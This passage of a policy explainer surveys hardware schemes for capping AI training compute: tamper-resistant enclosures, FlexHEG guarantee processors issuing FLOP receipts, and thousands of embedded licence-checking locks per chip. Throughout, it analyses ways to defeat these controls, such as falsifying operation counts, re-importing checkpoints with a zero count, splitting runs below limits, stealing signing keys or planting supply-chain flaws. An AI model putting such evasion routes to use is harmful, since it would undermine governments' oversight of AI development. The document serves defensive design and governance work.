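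The worst case is a false alarm with a shared cause, such as a cooling failure or power surge, which could affect thousands of chips in a building at once. Anderson lists vibration, power surges, electromagnetic interference and, above all, temperature as sources of trouble. Shipping is also a risk, because aircraft holds can get as cold as -40°C. Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that arrived dead.

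Anderson put the number of hardware security modules in use at tens of thousands, whereas there are about 20 million frontier AI chips. Manufacturers have made billions of smartcards and similar tamper-resistant chips, but these have weaker protection. Many smartcards have a sensor mesh on the surface of the chip, yet skilled attackers have got past such meshes with laboratory equipment that rents for about $100 an hour. When attackers broke its smartcards, a pay-TV company could post new ones to its customers, but replacing a fleet of AI chips would cost much more.

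The closest existing product may be the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* describes it as the first server with full anti-tamper protection certified at Level 4. If this is accurate, a manufacturer has already put a whole computer inside a tamper-protected enclosure, though not one with the heat output or network links of an AI server.

### The position in 2026

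AI companies have their own reason to want tamper-resistant chips, because a thief who copied a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) would get the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of work. In March 2026 a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states. The standard is meant to counter an attacker that could assign the equivalent of 1,000 experts to one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

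Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection wherever a chip handles unencrypted data, including its arithmetic circuits and main memory. Protecting only a small security processor would therefore not be enough. They want AI companies to involve chipmakers while a new chip's basic design can still change. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, but lists whether suitable chips will be available by then as an open question.

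In July 2026, after consulting more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government, Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Their proposed projects include a specification for tamper resistance against top-tier states and a tamper-resistant module containing a full GPU, neither of which exists yet. They consider the GPU module substantially harder to build than existing security modules and probably several years from production. For tamper resistance against states, they quote a development time of 18 months to four years. CNAS gave the same range in January 2024, so tamper-resistant hardware of this kind does not seem to have come any closer in two and a half years.

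Both documents are about protecting a chip for its owner. Thiergart and colleagues' design surrounds the chips with guards and hardened buildings, and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. A compute budget could not rely on the owner's guards unless outside inspectors were there too. If AI companies paid for a tamper-responsive shell to protect their models, the same shell could make a budget cheaper to enforce. But its designers would have to plan for budget enforcement from the start, because a chip that responds to tampering by erasing the model's weights can still be used to train another model.

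## FlexHEG: a supervising processor inside a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would control the work a chip does as well as protect its secrets. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which would monitor the chip's work, check it against a set of rules, and block violations if the rules required it. A compute budget is one possible rule. Petrie's firmware scheme applies a budget to each chip separately, whereas a group of FlexHEGs could limit the total compute that thousands of chips put into one model.

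The computer scientist David Dalrymple proposed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Because every chip would check its own compliance, an agreement would not need a register of chips or human inspectors.

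By April 2025, Dalrymple and three colleagues had retreated from part of this, concluding in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the original vision was probably infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot detect what its owner intends to do with a result. It would also be unreasonable to assume that a new technology was flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit the chips at first and would need a list of them. In a companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out how engineers might build a less ambitious version, preferably soon.

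### A processor on the data path

An AI chip's design is a trade secret and too complicated for outsiders to audit easily. The guarantee processor could be much smaller and simpler, and its maker could publish the design without revealing how the AI chip works. It would need a reliable clock, protected memory and circuits for encryption and signatures. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 blocks of arithmetic circuits they count on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat the work of one block and compare the results.

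The guarantee processor also needs trustworthy information about the AI chip. It might read the chip's memory, the instructions the chip receives, its network traffic, its performance counters or its power use. A rival state may not trust the chip that contains the counters, and an attacker might falsify memory readings before they reach the guarantee processor. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, but it provides much less detail. If the processor combined several sources, an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

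The most secure design in the study puts the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. It can stop a forbidden transfer, whereas a passive monitor can only report one. Auditors can also treat the AI chip as a sealed box and examine what goes in and comes out, which should make the design easier to adapt to new chips.

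An interlock also shows which chips exchange data. An auditor needs this information to find out whether 100,000 chips are working on one model.

The interlocks would encrypt the traffic between enclosures. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the encrypted key to the approved recipients. A chip without the key cannot take part in the job. An agreement could therefore also limit the number of chips in a cluster and require an outside authority to approve each list of recipients.

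An interlock closer to the chip's arithmetic circuits can monitor more data but has to work faster, so the best place for it is a compromise. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over its connection towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern controllers already encrypt data and contain programmable processors, and data-centre operators can replace them; Amazon, for example, fits its own.

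But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data over direct links that bypass the network controller, so an interlock there would have to either treat the rack as a single machine or also read the chips' memory. Petrie and Aarne propose reading the memory. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings, and that Nvidia's confidential computing, as of 2025, prevented outside devices from reading a chip's memory at all.

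### Receipts for work done on many chips

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Counting each chip's operations separately cannot enforce this rule, so a FlexHEG attaches the count to the data instead. Whenever a chip sends another chip an intermediate result, such as partly trained weights, its guarantee processor sends a verifiable receipt with it. The receipt lists every chip whose work could have influenced the result and how many operations each performed.

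Petrie and Aarne sketch the procedure as follows.

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero. It then updates the count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock sends its whole log first.
4. The receiving interlock adds any session that is missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two figures.

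A result's total is the sum of the entries in its log. In the example below, which extends one from the study, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B | With only a single total on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 | B has 2,000 |
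| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and count its first 2,000 operations twice. The log prevents this double counting because chip A can match its own session number in the receipt. If A then performs another 500 operations and sends the result to B, B raises its figure for A from 2,000 to 2,500 and the total becomes 3,500.

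The same method distinguishes two fleets that would look identical under Petrie's licences. In the first, 100,000 chips perform 10^21 FLOP each on a single training run. Their logs merge as they exchange data, so the total approaches 10^26 FLOP however the owner labels the job. In the second, the same number of chips answer customers' questions in separate groups of 72. Each group's log records only 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP of new work, in addition to the compute used to train the model. The guarantee processors could block the training run's next step if it would exceed the limit, and let the second fleet keep running.

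The developer does not have to show anyone the detailed log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how guarantee processors could combine receipts from several chips into one total and turn that total into a signed statement that a model used less than a given number of FLOP. A developer could also use receipts to show that no secret training run took place, by accounting for a data centre's full capacity, including idle time.

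Each log entry needs about 30 bytes, so a log for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes. A modern network controller could send that in about 0.3 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange, though it would burden short, frequent messages unless some chips summarised the logs of others. A full record of every operation would be far larger. At their estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second.

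### Where the count could go wrong

The total in a log is closer to an upper limit than an exact measurement. If chip A had also performed 500 operations on an unrelated job since its last restart, the log would include them, because the interlock cannot detect that they did not affect the result. But the log can omit work that a chip discards without sending, such as failed attempts to generate training data.

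A more serious gap is that Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can count the operations on its own chip. They suggest using performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power use, but an owner might interfere with any of these. They hope to strengthen the count by having the software declare each operation as the chip performs it, while the guarantee processor repeats a random sample and compares the results. If it repeated one operation in 192, someone who had falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. However, this tests only declared operations. Undeclared work would have to be detected from timing or power use, and whether those measurements can confirm the declarations is an open research question.

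A developer might also save a partly trained model at the limit, then bring it back from outside the cluster as if it were ordinary data, with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor should inspect large amounts of incoming data and sign a digital fingerprint of them. Alternatively, the interlock could refuse the data until a fixed time after an outsider first recorded the fingerprint. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer could still reach 10^27 FLOP in stages, but would need at least 30 months.

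The count also excludes any computation done after data leaves the system, so a developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them on ordinary chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests setting the limit low enough to leave a margin for this, and requiring developers to report their training runs so that a regulator could notice many similar ones.

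### Checking past use and binding future use

Whether the enclosure must react to tampering depends on what the owner has promised. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if a country wants to show that its chips stayed within a limit during the past year. Inspectors can believe the signed receipts if the seals are intact, or reject them and demand an explanation if the seals are broken. The enclosure doesn't need to do more, because a country that no longer cares about being caught has no reason to offer the evidence.

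If the country promises that its chips will stay within the limit next year, the enclosure needs more than a seal. It has to disable the chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor or its keys. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this. For example, a stored electrical charge could destroy vital circuits, and engineers could add this to existing designs. Thousands of one-time switches spread through the chip could also disable it, but the manufacturer would have to include them from the start. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

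Funders and designers disagree about how much a tamper response can achieve. Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, says that openly hostile states probably cannot be stopped from tampering successfully, and describes attackers who fear detection as the "sweet spot" for technical measures. The 2024 memo demanded much more. Petrie and Aarne say only that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most attackers, and recommend starting with tamper evidence. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an openly hostile state.

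### Four routes and a deadline of 2027

FlexHEG functions do not all require a new chip. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add them.

| Route | Security | Speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware integrated into the chip or its circuit board | Best, since signals inside a chip are hard to alter | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Does nothing for chips already sold |
| Hardware retrofitted to existing chips | Depends on the enclosure, since attackers may find the parts easier to disconnect | 2 to 4 years if it fits existing systems easily | Needs a secure supply chain and the data centre's cooperation |
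| Firmware update | Limited to the protections already on the device | Faster than new hardware | Needs the manufacturer's signature and is hard to audit |
| Software in a protected area of the server's processor | Weakest against a skilled attacker with physical access | Fastest, along with firmware | Can document use but cannot stop the owner from running other software |

The software route has looked weaker since the *TEE.fail* attack on these protected areas. It could still help a domestic regulator whose companies have much to lose if caught cheating. It would also let programmers develop automatic checks now and move them to dedicated hardware later.

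The estimate for integrated hardware has two parts. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale. Protected chips would therefore take over 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin serious work. If that work had begun in April 2025, when the study appeared, they would have taken over between the start of 2029 and early 2033. If it began in December 2026, they would take over between August 2030 and late 2034. The second part assumes that the total stock of computing power continues to grow quickly, because new chips displace old ones only by outnumbering or outperforming them.

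Yet the study's goal was to have FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies planned to build very large data centres between 2025 and 2030, and developers may keep using the hardware in them well into the 2030s. Even on the shortest estimate, integrated hardware would arrive after most of that construction. A retrofit could work with chips already designed or sold. It could also help if governments signed a treaty at short notice, or if a treaty covered a country that cannot buy the newest chips.

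Retrofitting made the goal conceivable but still very ambitious. Petrie and Aarne expected a tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years and a complete system two to four years, so only the faster end of the range fell within 2027. A separate team could do much of the work but would still need help from the companies that make or manage the parts. If the parts were hard to integrate, the work would have to wait for the chip designers.

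Repairs may be the biggest obstacle for a retrofitted enclosure. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Some faults require a technician to open the enclosure, which would break a seal each time. Petrie and Aarne therefore want researchers to find out how often AI chips need maintenance and how much operators could reduce that.

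### Money, prototypes and tests

Most of the known funding has come from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited engineers to build prototypes within 12 months. It rated the components by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a proven system in use). Most were at levels 2 to 4, between an idea and a laboratory test, and the fund wanted them at 6 or 7, where engineers demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions.

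The fund's list of results, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), recommends $4.1 million in grants, $2.7 million of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The largest amounts were $1.3 million for two projects on security layers and standards at the company Earendil, and $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design. The list also recommends $461,000 for TamperSec and about $1 million for university teams in the United States.

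These grants are small compared with the task. Petrie and Aarne propose a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate projects on the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks. Their estimates for the four projects total 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system. If a person-year costs $250,000, the fund's $4.1 million would pay for about 16.

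Longview Philanthropy later offered between $2 million and $10 million for hardware mechanisms of all kinds, with a preference for firmware and retrofits. It also considered offering a similar sum to found an organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs in two to three years. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed research programme.

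The 2024 memo predicted that a concentrated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside. Such a device is suited to retrofitting and could expose a false count of operations if the chip drew more power than the declared work required. But power measurements alone cannot show which chip's results went into which model, so they could not replace the receipts. Their study gives no accuracy figures for the prototype and reports no test against an attacker. It also mentions an experimental enclosure that uses radio waves to detect intrusion, which researchers had tested only with metal probes.

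Nvidia has since developed one of the building blocks to protect customers' data. In January 2026 it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts the traffic between all 72 of its GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Petrie and Aarne had to work with systems whose confidential computing did not yet extend across several servers, a limitation the new rack removes. But the encryption does not count FLOP or give a treaty body any control over what the rack may do.

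The tamper-resistant GPU module that Gekker and colleagues want is still only a proposal, and FlexHEGs will almost certainly not be ready for large-scale use by 2027 unless a manufacturer has privately made a lot of progress.

### A single point of failure

The guarantee processor enforces all the rules, so an attacker who defeats it removes them all at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. Independent tamper sensors and several layers of enclosure would add protection. The voting scheme should help if one manufacturer makes a mistake or hides a weakness, but it is less useful against someone who disconnects all three processors from the AI chip. That danger is greatest for retrofitted parts, and Petrie later proposed building thousands of locks into the chip.

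One compromised FlexHEG could also affect its neighbours. To save effort, each guarantee processor in the proposed design uses a single key for all the chips that receive its data. Someone who extracted the key from one recipient could read the sender's messages or forge new ones, perhaps with a false FLOP log. Each sender could limit forgery by regularly using a second key, which it never shares, to sign a summary of what it has sent.

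### What it would cost to run

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would accept a cost increase of 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the scheme. Encryption could account for much of that increase. They estimate that encrypting the traffic between neighbouring chips would take 3% of an H100's computing power. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting only the traffic towards the wider network 0.5%.

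The enclosure's boundary therefore greatly affects the overhead of protecting traffic. If the memory is inside, its traffic needs no encryption, and if a whole rack is inside, only traffic between racks does. The processors could reduce the overhead by checking a random sample of messages and leaving the rest unprotected, but outsiders could then read the data, and an attacker would have some chance of changing a message unnoticed.

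### Trust in the designers

A government has to believe that a rival's engineers have not hidden a weakness in the guarantee processor. Dalrymple (2025), in the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, included this kind of trust in the definition, so that a device counts as a FlexHEG only if its owner can trust it not to violate the owner's confidentiality. Dalrymple cited an American military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that programmers can write software without exploitable flaws, but also said that some problems in building a FlexHEG were not completely solved.

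Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running some of the checks on FPGAs, whose regular structure makes hidden changes easier to find. These measures work best for a small digital circuit. They admit that a state taking part in the design might introduce subtle physical weaknesses into the enclosure or the interlock, which would be very hard to rule out. A state might also plant a means of sabotaging other countries' chips.

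Openness also conflicts with the secrecy that helps protect anti-tamper sensors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required grantees to publish their work by default but allowed an exception for tamper-evident components that might become less effective if their details were published.

*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a way to avoid the problem. A cluster's operator would have to prove to an outside verifier that it had run no undeclared work, without either side having to trust a special processor. This could replace FlexHEGs for checking past use, but it would not block a forbidden training run in advance.

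### Who sets the rules

A chip that enforces rules set abroad may look like a threat to national sovereignty, particularly if an update could shut down a country's data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a global system for controlling computation could invite serious abuse. It proposes requiring several major states to sign every change, so that no government could impose a rule alone. Petrie and Aarne add that replacing the whole system could require more signatures than adjusting a number within an agreed range.

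The requirement also slows the repair of flaws, and owners could ignore an update unless the chip refused to work without it. One suggestion is to make chips install an update every three months. Owners could then delay an unwelcome rule by up to three months, but a shorter interval would create more work for honest owners. A chip could also keep a basic set of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, such as running in small clusters, but the manufacturer could not then force owners to fix a mistake in that set.

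Countries that reject outside control could use FlexHEGs only to verify each other's claims. They could also bind their own chips for a fixed period if their rivals did the same. They would renew the commitment well before it expired, so that a refusal to renew would serve as a warning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reports a simple model in which such agreements are stable if a country that breaks the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on beliefs that governments may not share. A country that can make its own advanced chips could also leave gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors.

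## Embedded off-switches: thousands of locks inside one chip

Petrie's firmware scheme depends on a single licence checker, and a FlexHEG depends on one guarantee processor or at most a few. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) responds to this weakness by proposing thousands of separate locks in the circuits of each AI chip. Each lock, called a security block, is a small circuit that checks its own licence and, without one, stops doing a small job that the rest of the chip needs.

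The chip needs no sealed enclosure, so technicians can cool and repair the server as usual. But the blocks must be built in during manufacturing, so the design cannot be added to existing chips and would take about as long to spread as a FlexHEG built into new chips.

### From a random number to a halt

A regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. A security block therefore stays off unless it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle a train driver has to keep holding.

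Petrie's design works as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a random number of 128 bits.
2. A small controller on the chip collects the numbers, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks that its licence matches its own number and carries a genuine signature. If so, the block adds a stated amount to its allowance.
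5. The allowance falls by one each time the block does its job. At zero, the block stops.

The job can be almost anything essential to the chip. One block might add numbers, and another might send data left or right according to the first digit of its address. The controller does not need strong protection, because it only carries messages and cannot forge a signature.

The random numbers stop an owner from reusing old licences, as in Petrie's firmware design for chips with too little secure memory. They also mean that every restart requires a new exchange with the regulator. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, so that a broken connection does not stop a data centre. But a chip that restarts while the connection is down has to stay idle until new licences arrive.

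Each block counts only its own work, such as additions or packets of data, not the chip's total. To enforce a compute budget, the regulator would have to set the allowances so that blocks with different jobs ran out at about the same time. Like the firmware scheme, the blocks cannot show which chips are training a model together. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models, or keep a signed log of the work each block has allowed, but does not give a design for either.

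### Small blocks and many signatures

The signature checker takes up most of a block. Compact circuits for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, need about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator might need only 70 more. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would contain 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

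Petrie also estimates the chance that a block will generate a number the regulator has already licensed, which would let the owner reuse an old licence. In a footnote, Petrie multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years to get 36 × 10^12 licences. The correct product is 3.65 × 10^12, and the printed figure would fit 10,000 blocks per chip.

The mistake does not affect the conclusion. With 2^128 possible numbers, the chance of a match on each attempt is about 10^-25 using the printed figure and 10^-26 using the corrected one. At the corrected chance, ten billion blocks each generating a new number every second would take about 300 million years on average to produce the first match.

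A poor random number generator would be a much bigger problem. If only 40 of the 128 bits were unpredictable, the generator could produce only about 1.1 trillion different numbers, fewer than the number of licences in Petrie's example. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness so that an attacker would have to interfere with all of them.

The exchange of numbers and licences also grows with the number of blocks. Petrie says that each chip would send out roughly 10 kilobytes, which is about right for 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Both amounts are small, though operators of isolated data centres may worry that random-looking output could hide stolen data. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and renewed twice a day, the regulator would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second, compared with 33 a second for 20 million chips under weekly firmware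 licences. A large automated system would have to use the signing keys constantly, which makes them harder to guard than keys in a safe.

### Odds that favour the defender

In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of locks can reverse this imbalance, because the attacker has to defeat them one after another without damaging the chip. The table shows the chance that the chip still works after all the attempts, assuming that each attempt to alter a block carries a small, independent risk of ruining the chip.

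| Risk of ruining the chip at each block | 1,000 blocks altered | 5,000 blocks altered | 10,000 blocks altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

These risk figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the number of blocks matters. An attacker who ruins a chip only once in 1,000 attempts is very skilled, but would almost never get through 10,000 blocks without ruining the chip.

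Petrie is inconsistent about how many security blocks an attacker has to defeat, writing "every single security block" in one place and "the majority" in another. The number depends on the chip's layout. If every calculation passes through blocks all over the chip, a few that still work can spoil the result. But if each block controls one of many parallel circuits, an attacker might defeat some blocks and use only the circuits they control. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so a partly unlocked chip could still be useful. To prevent this, Petrie would have auditors check that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

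An electrical attack like the $8 one on Nvidia's mining card would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. Petrie would vary the timing of their checks, so that one disturbance could not disrupt them all at once, and add detectors that reset a block's allowance. To protect against direct editing of the circuits, designers could place the lock's transistors right beside the ones they control, so that a slip would damage both. The smallest features on the newest chips are also too fine for most common editing tools to resolve.

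Having so many locks could also cause problems for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance each year of getting stuck off, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a stuck block every year, or about 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Petrie expects the testing methods used for other chip components to keep such faults under control.

### Flaws that all the blocks share

The calculation in the table assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all 10,000 are copies of one design, a logical error in that design could let an attacker defeat every block on every chip. The attack would then be as scalable as one on firmware, however many blocks the manufacturer added.

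Petrie would therefore mix several designs on the same chip. Some blocks could use different signature algorithms, and three other variants each remove something that might fail.

- **No random number generator.** The block combines its identity number with a count of the licences it has used. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of one-way memory in each block. An attacker might interfere with the voltage supply that writes to this memory.
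- **No public-key cryptography.** Each block shares a secret key with the regulator. An attacker who extracted one key would unlock only one block, but the regulator would have to protect 10,000 keys for every chip.
- **No cryptography at all.** The block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second. This estimate is rough, and a real design would probably need more bits to be safe.

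If a chip's locks were split equally among four designs, a flaw in one design would leave 7,500 locks in place. But the manufacturer would have to check four circuits instead of one, and a mistake in any of them could stop honest customers from using their chips.

Mixing designs does not help if someone steals the regulator's signing keys. Petrie again recommends requiring several signatories, and also recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules and giving different batches of chips different keys. Using different keys for each batch matters more here than in the firmware scheme, where the manufacturer could issue an update with a new key. The main embedded design fixes the public key in the silicon, so a stolen signing key would work on the affected chips for as long as they are in use.

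Losing the keys would be just as serious, because the chips would stop and nobody could restart them. Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups in several countries or regions, though each copy gives a thief another target.

### A secret project or an open attack by a state

Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The blocks must also not give anyone a way to shut down legitimate users' chips, leak their data or alter their results. Petrie considers two attackers. The primary one is a secret project outside government, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The other is a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. The state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

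With a budget of $1 billion, the project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, more than three times the $30,000 price in the earlier examples. But if it had to alter 5,000 blocks on every chip, it would need 50 million successful changes and could spend only $20 on each. It would do better to spend the money finding a flaw that the blocks share or stealing the signing keys.

Petrie presents the design as significantly more secure than firmware and intends it mainly as a defense against the secret project. The paper calls the state threat model "ambitious" and does not claim that the design meets it. It reports no prototype or physical test, so even the claim about the secret project is based on reasoning alone.

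The blocks should still make an open attack harder, because a state that had to alter chips one by one would be as unlikely to succeed as any other attacker.

A state that took part in making the chips could more easily plant the same weakness in all of them. Ansari regards this kind of supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat. In response, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If a factory had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspection destroys the chips, so this sample would cost $9 million at $30,000 per chip.

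The inspectors would still have to notice a small change among 80 billion transistors. Photographs can show whether a chip matches its design, but not whether the design has a weakness. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, warn that flaws introduced before manufacture can go undetected until the chips are in use. They also show how AI could help auditors. Their automated system tested one component of an open-source Nvidia accelerator with 31 simulated requests, and the component accepted all of them without checking whether the sender had permission. Whether this is dangerous depends on the rest of the chip. Auditors of embedded off-switches would have to look for a similar gap, a path through the chip that no block controls.

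### Is 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari doubts that such a small block has room for strong protection. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that defences against physical attack need space, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks Petrie's figure omits most of this. Attackers with commercially available equipment might discover a block's secrets by measuring its power use, or interfere with its licence check. The blocks are also spread across the chip with no barrier around them, whereas a FlexHEG's designers can concentrate their defences on one enclosure.

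The main design checks signatures with a public key, so its blocks hold no secret that power measurements could reveal. The two variants that share secrets with the regulator do have this weakness. Interference with the licence check could affect any of the designs.

Larger blocks may fit. If proper protection made each one five times bigger, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%, or the manufacturer could keep to 0.5% and include only 2,000. Ansari's objection is therefore mainly to Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block, and a designer could answer it by using more of the chip's area or fewer blocks. Thousands of blocks could also complicate the chip's layout, as Petrie admits. The proper size of a protected block will remain uncertain until somebody builds one and tries to break it.

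For international agreements, Ansari prefers FlexHEG-style enclosures to distributed blocks. A manufacturer could also use both, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as a possible extra defence.

### Locks that nobody can repair

Fixing the keys and algorithms in silicon prevents a firmware release from removing the locks by mistake, as an Nvidia driver did with most of the company's mining limit in 2021. It also prevents an attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key from replacing the locks with something weaker. But it prevents the manufacturer from repairing them if the algorithm turns out to be weak.

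An attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, published in July 2026, shows how this could happen. HAWK's designers, including researchers at Leiden University, wanted it to resist quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Such schemes matter for security blocks because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ECDSA, and Petrie wants some of the blocks to be quantum-resistant. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had passed two years of expert review.

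Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, then found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this type of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work to recover a signing key from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million.

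That version was only a test target, and Anthropic's program could break it in less than four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the size of HAWK's parameters would have restored its strength but made it uncompetitive.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nothing needed replacing. If a manufacturer had already built it into security blocks, the locks would probably still have worked, because the versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack. But the estimated work to attack HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 to 2^108 steps, so the chips would have lost much of their safety margin, and the manufacturer could not have restored it. An algorithm can also fail completely. Anthropic gives the example of SIKE, a candidate in an earlier competition, which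 researchers broke in an hour on a laptop.

A chip whose circuits are final in 2027 might go on sale in 2029 and still be useful in the mid-2030s. Its algorithms would have to withstand nearly a decade of attacks by steadily better AI models. If each search for a weakness cost as much as the HAWK attack, a $1 billion project could pay for 10,000 of them. Most would probably find nothing, but one success could open every block that used the algorithm.

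Petrie again recommends variety, with several algorithms on each chip and some blocks that use no cryptography. This is a good defense against the failure of one algorithm, provided the remaining blocks can stop the chip by themselves. Designers could also have AI models search each algorithm for weaknesses before building it into the chip, as Anthropic hopes people will do with new standards. They might still have to choose between older algorithms that quantum computers could break and newer ones that experts have studied for only a few years.

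### Interest from chip designers

No chip designer is publicly known to have adopted Petrie's security blocks. In April 2026 Ansari described embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie has continued to work on the idea, and Ma, Forzani and colleagues list a 2026 code repository, "Security Block Architecture", by Petrie and Peter Drotos. They also cite Petrie's cryptographic checks as a way to authenticate the signal that triggers a hardware limit.
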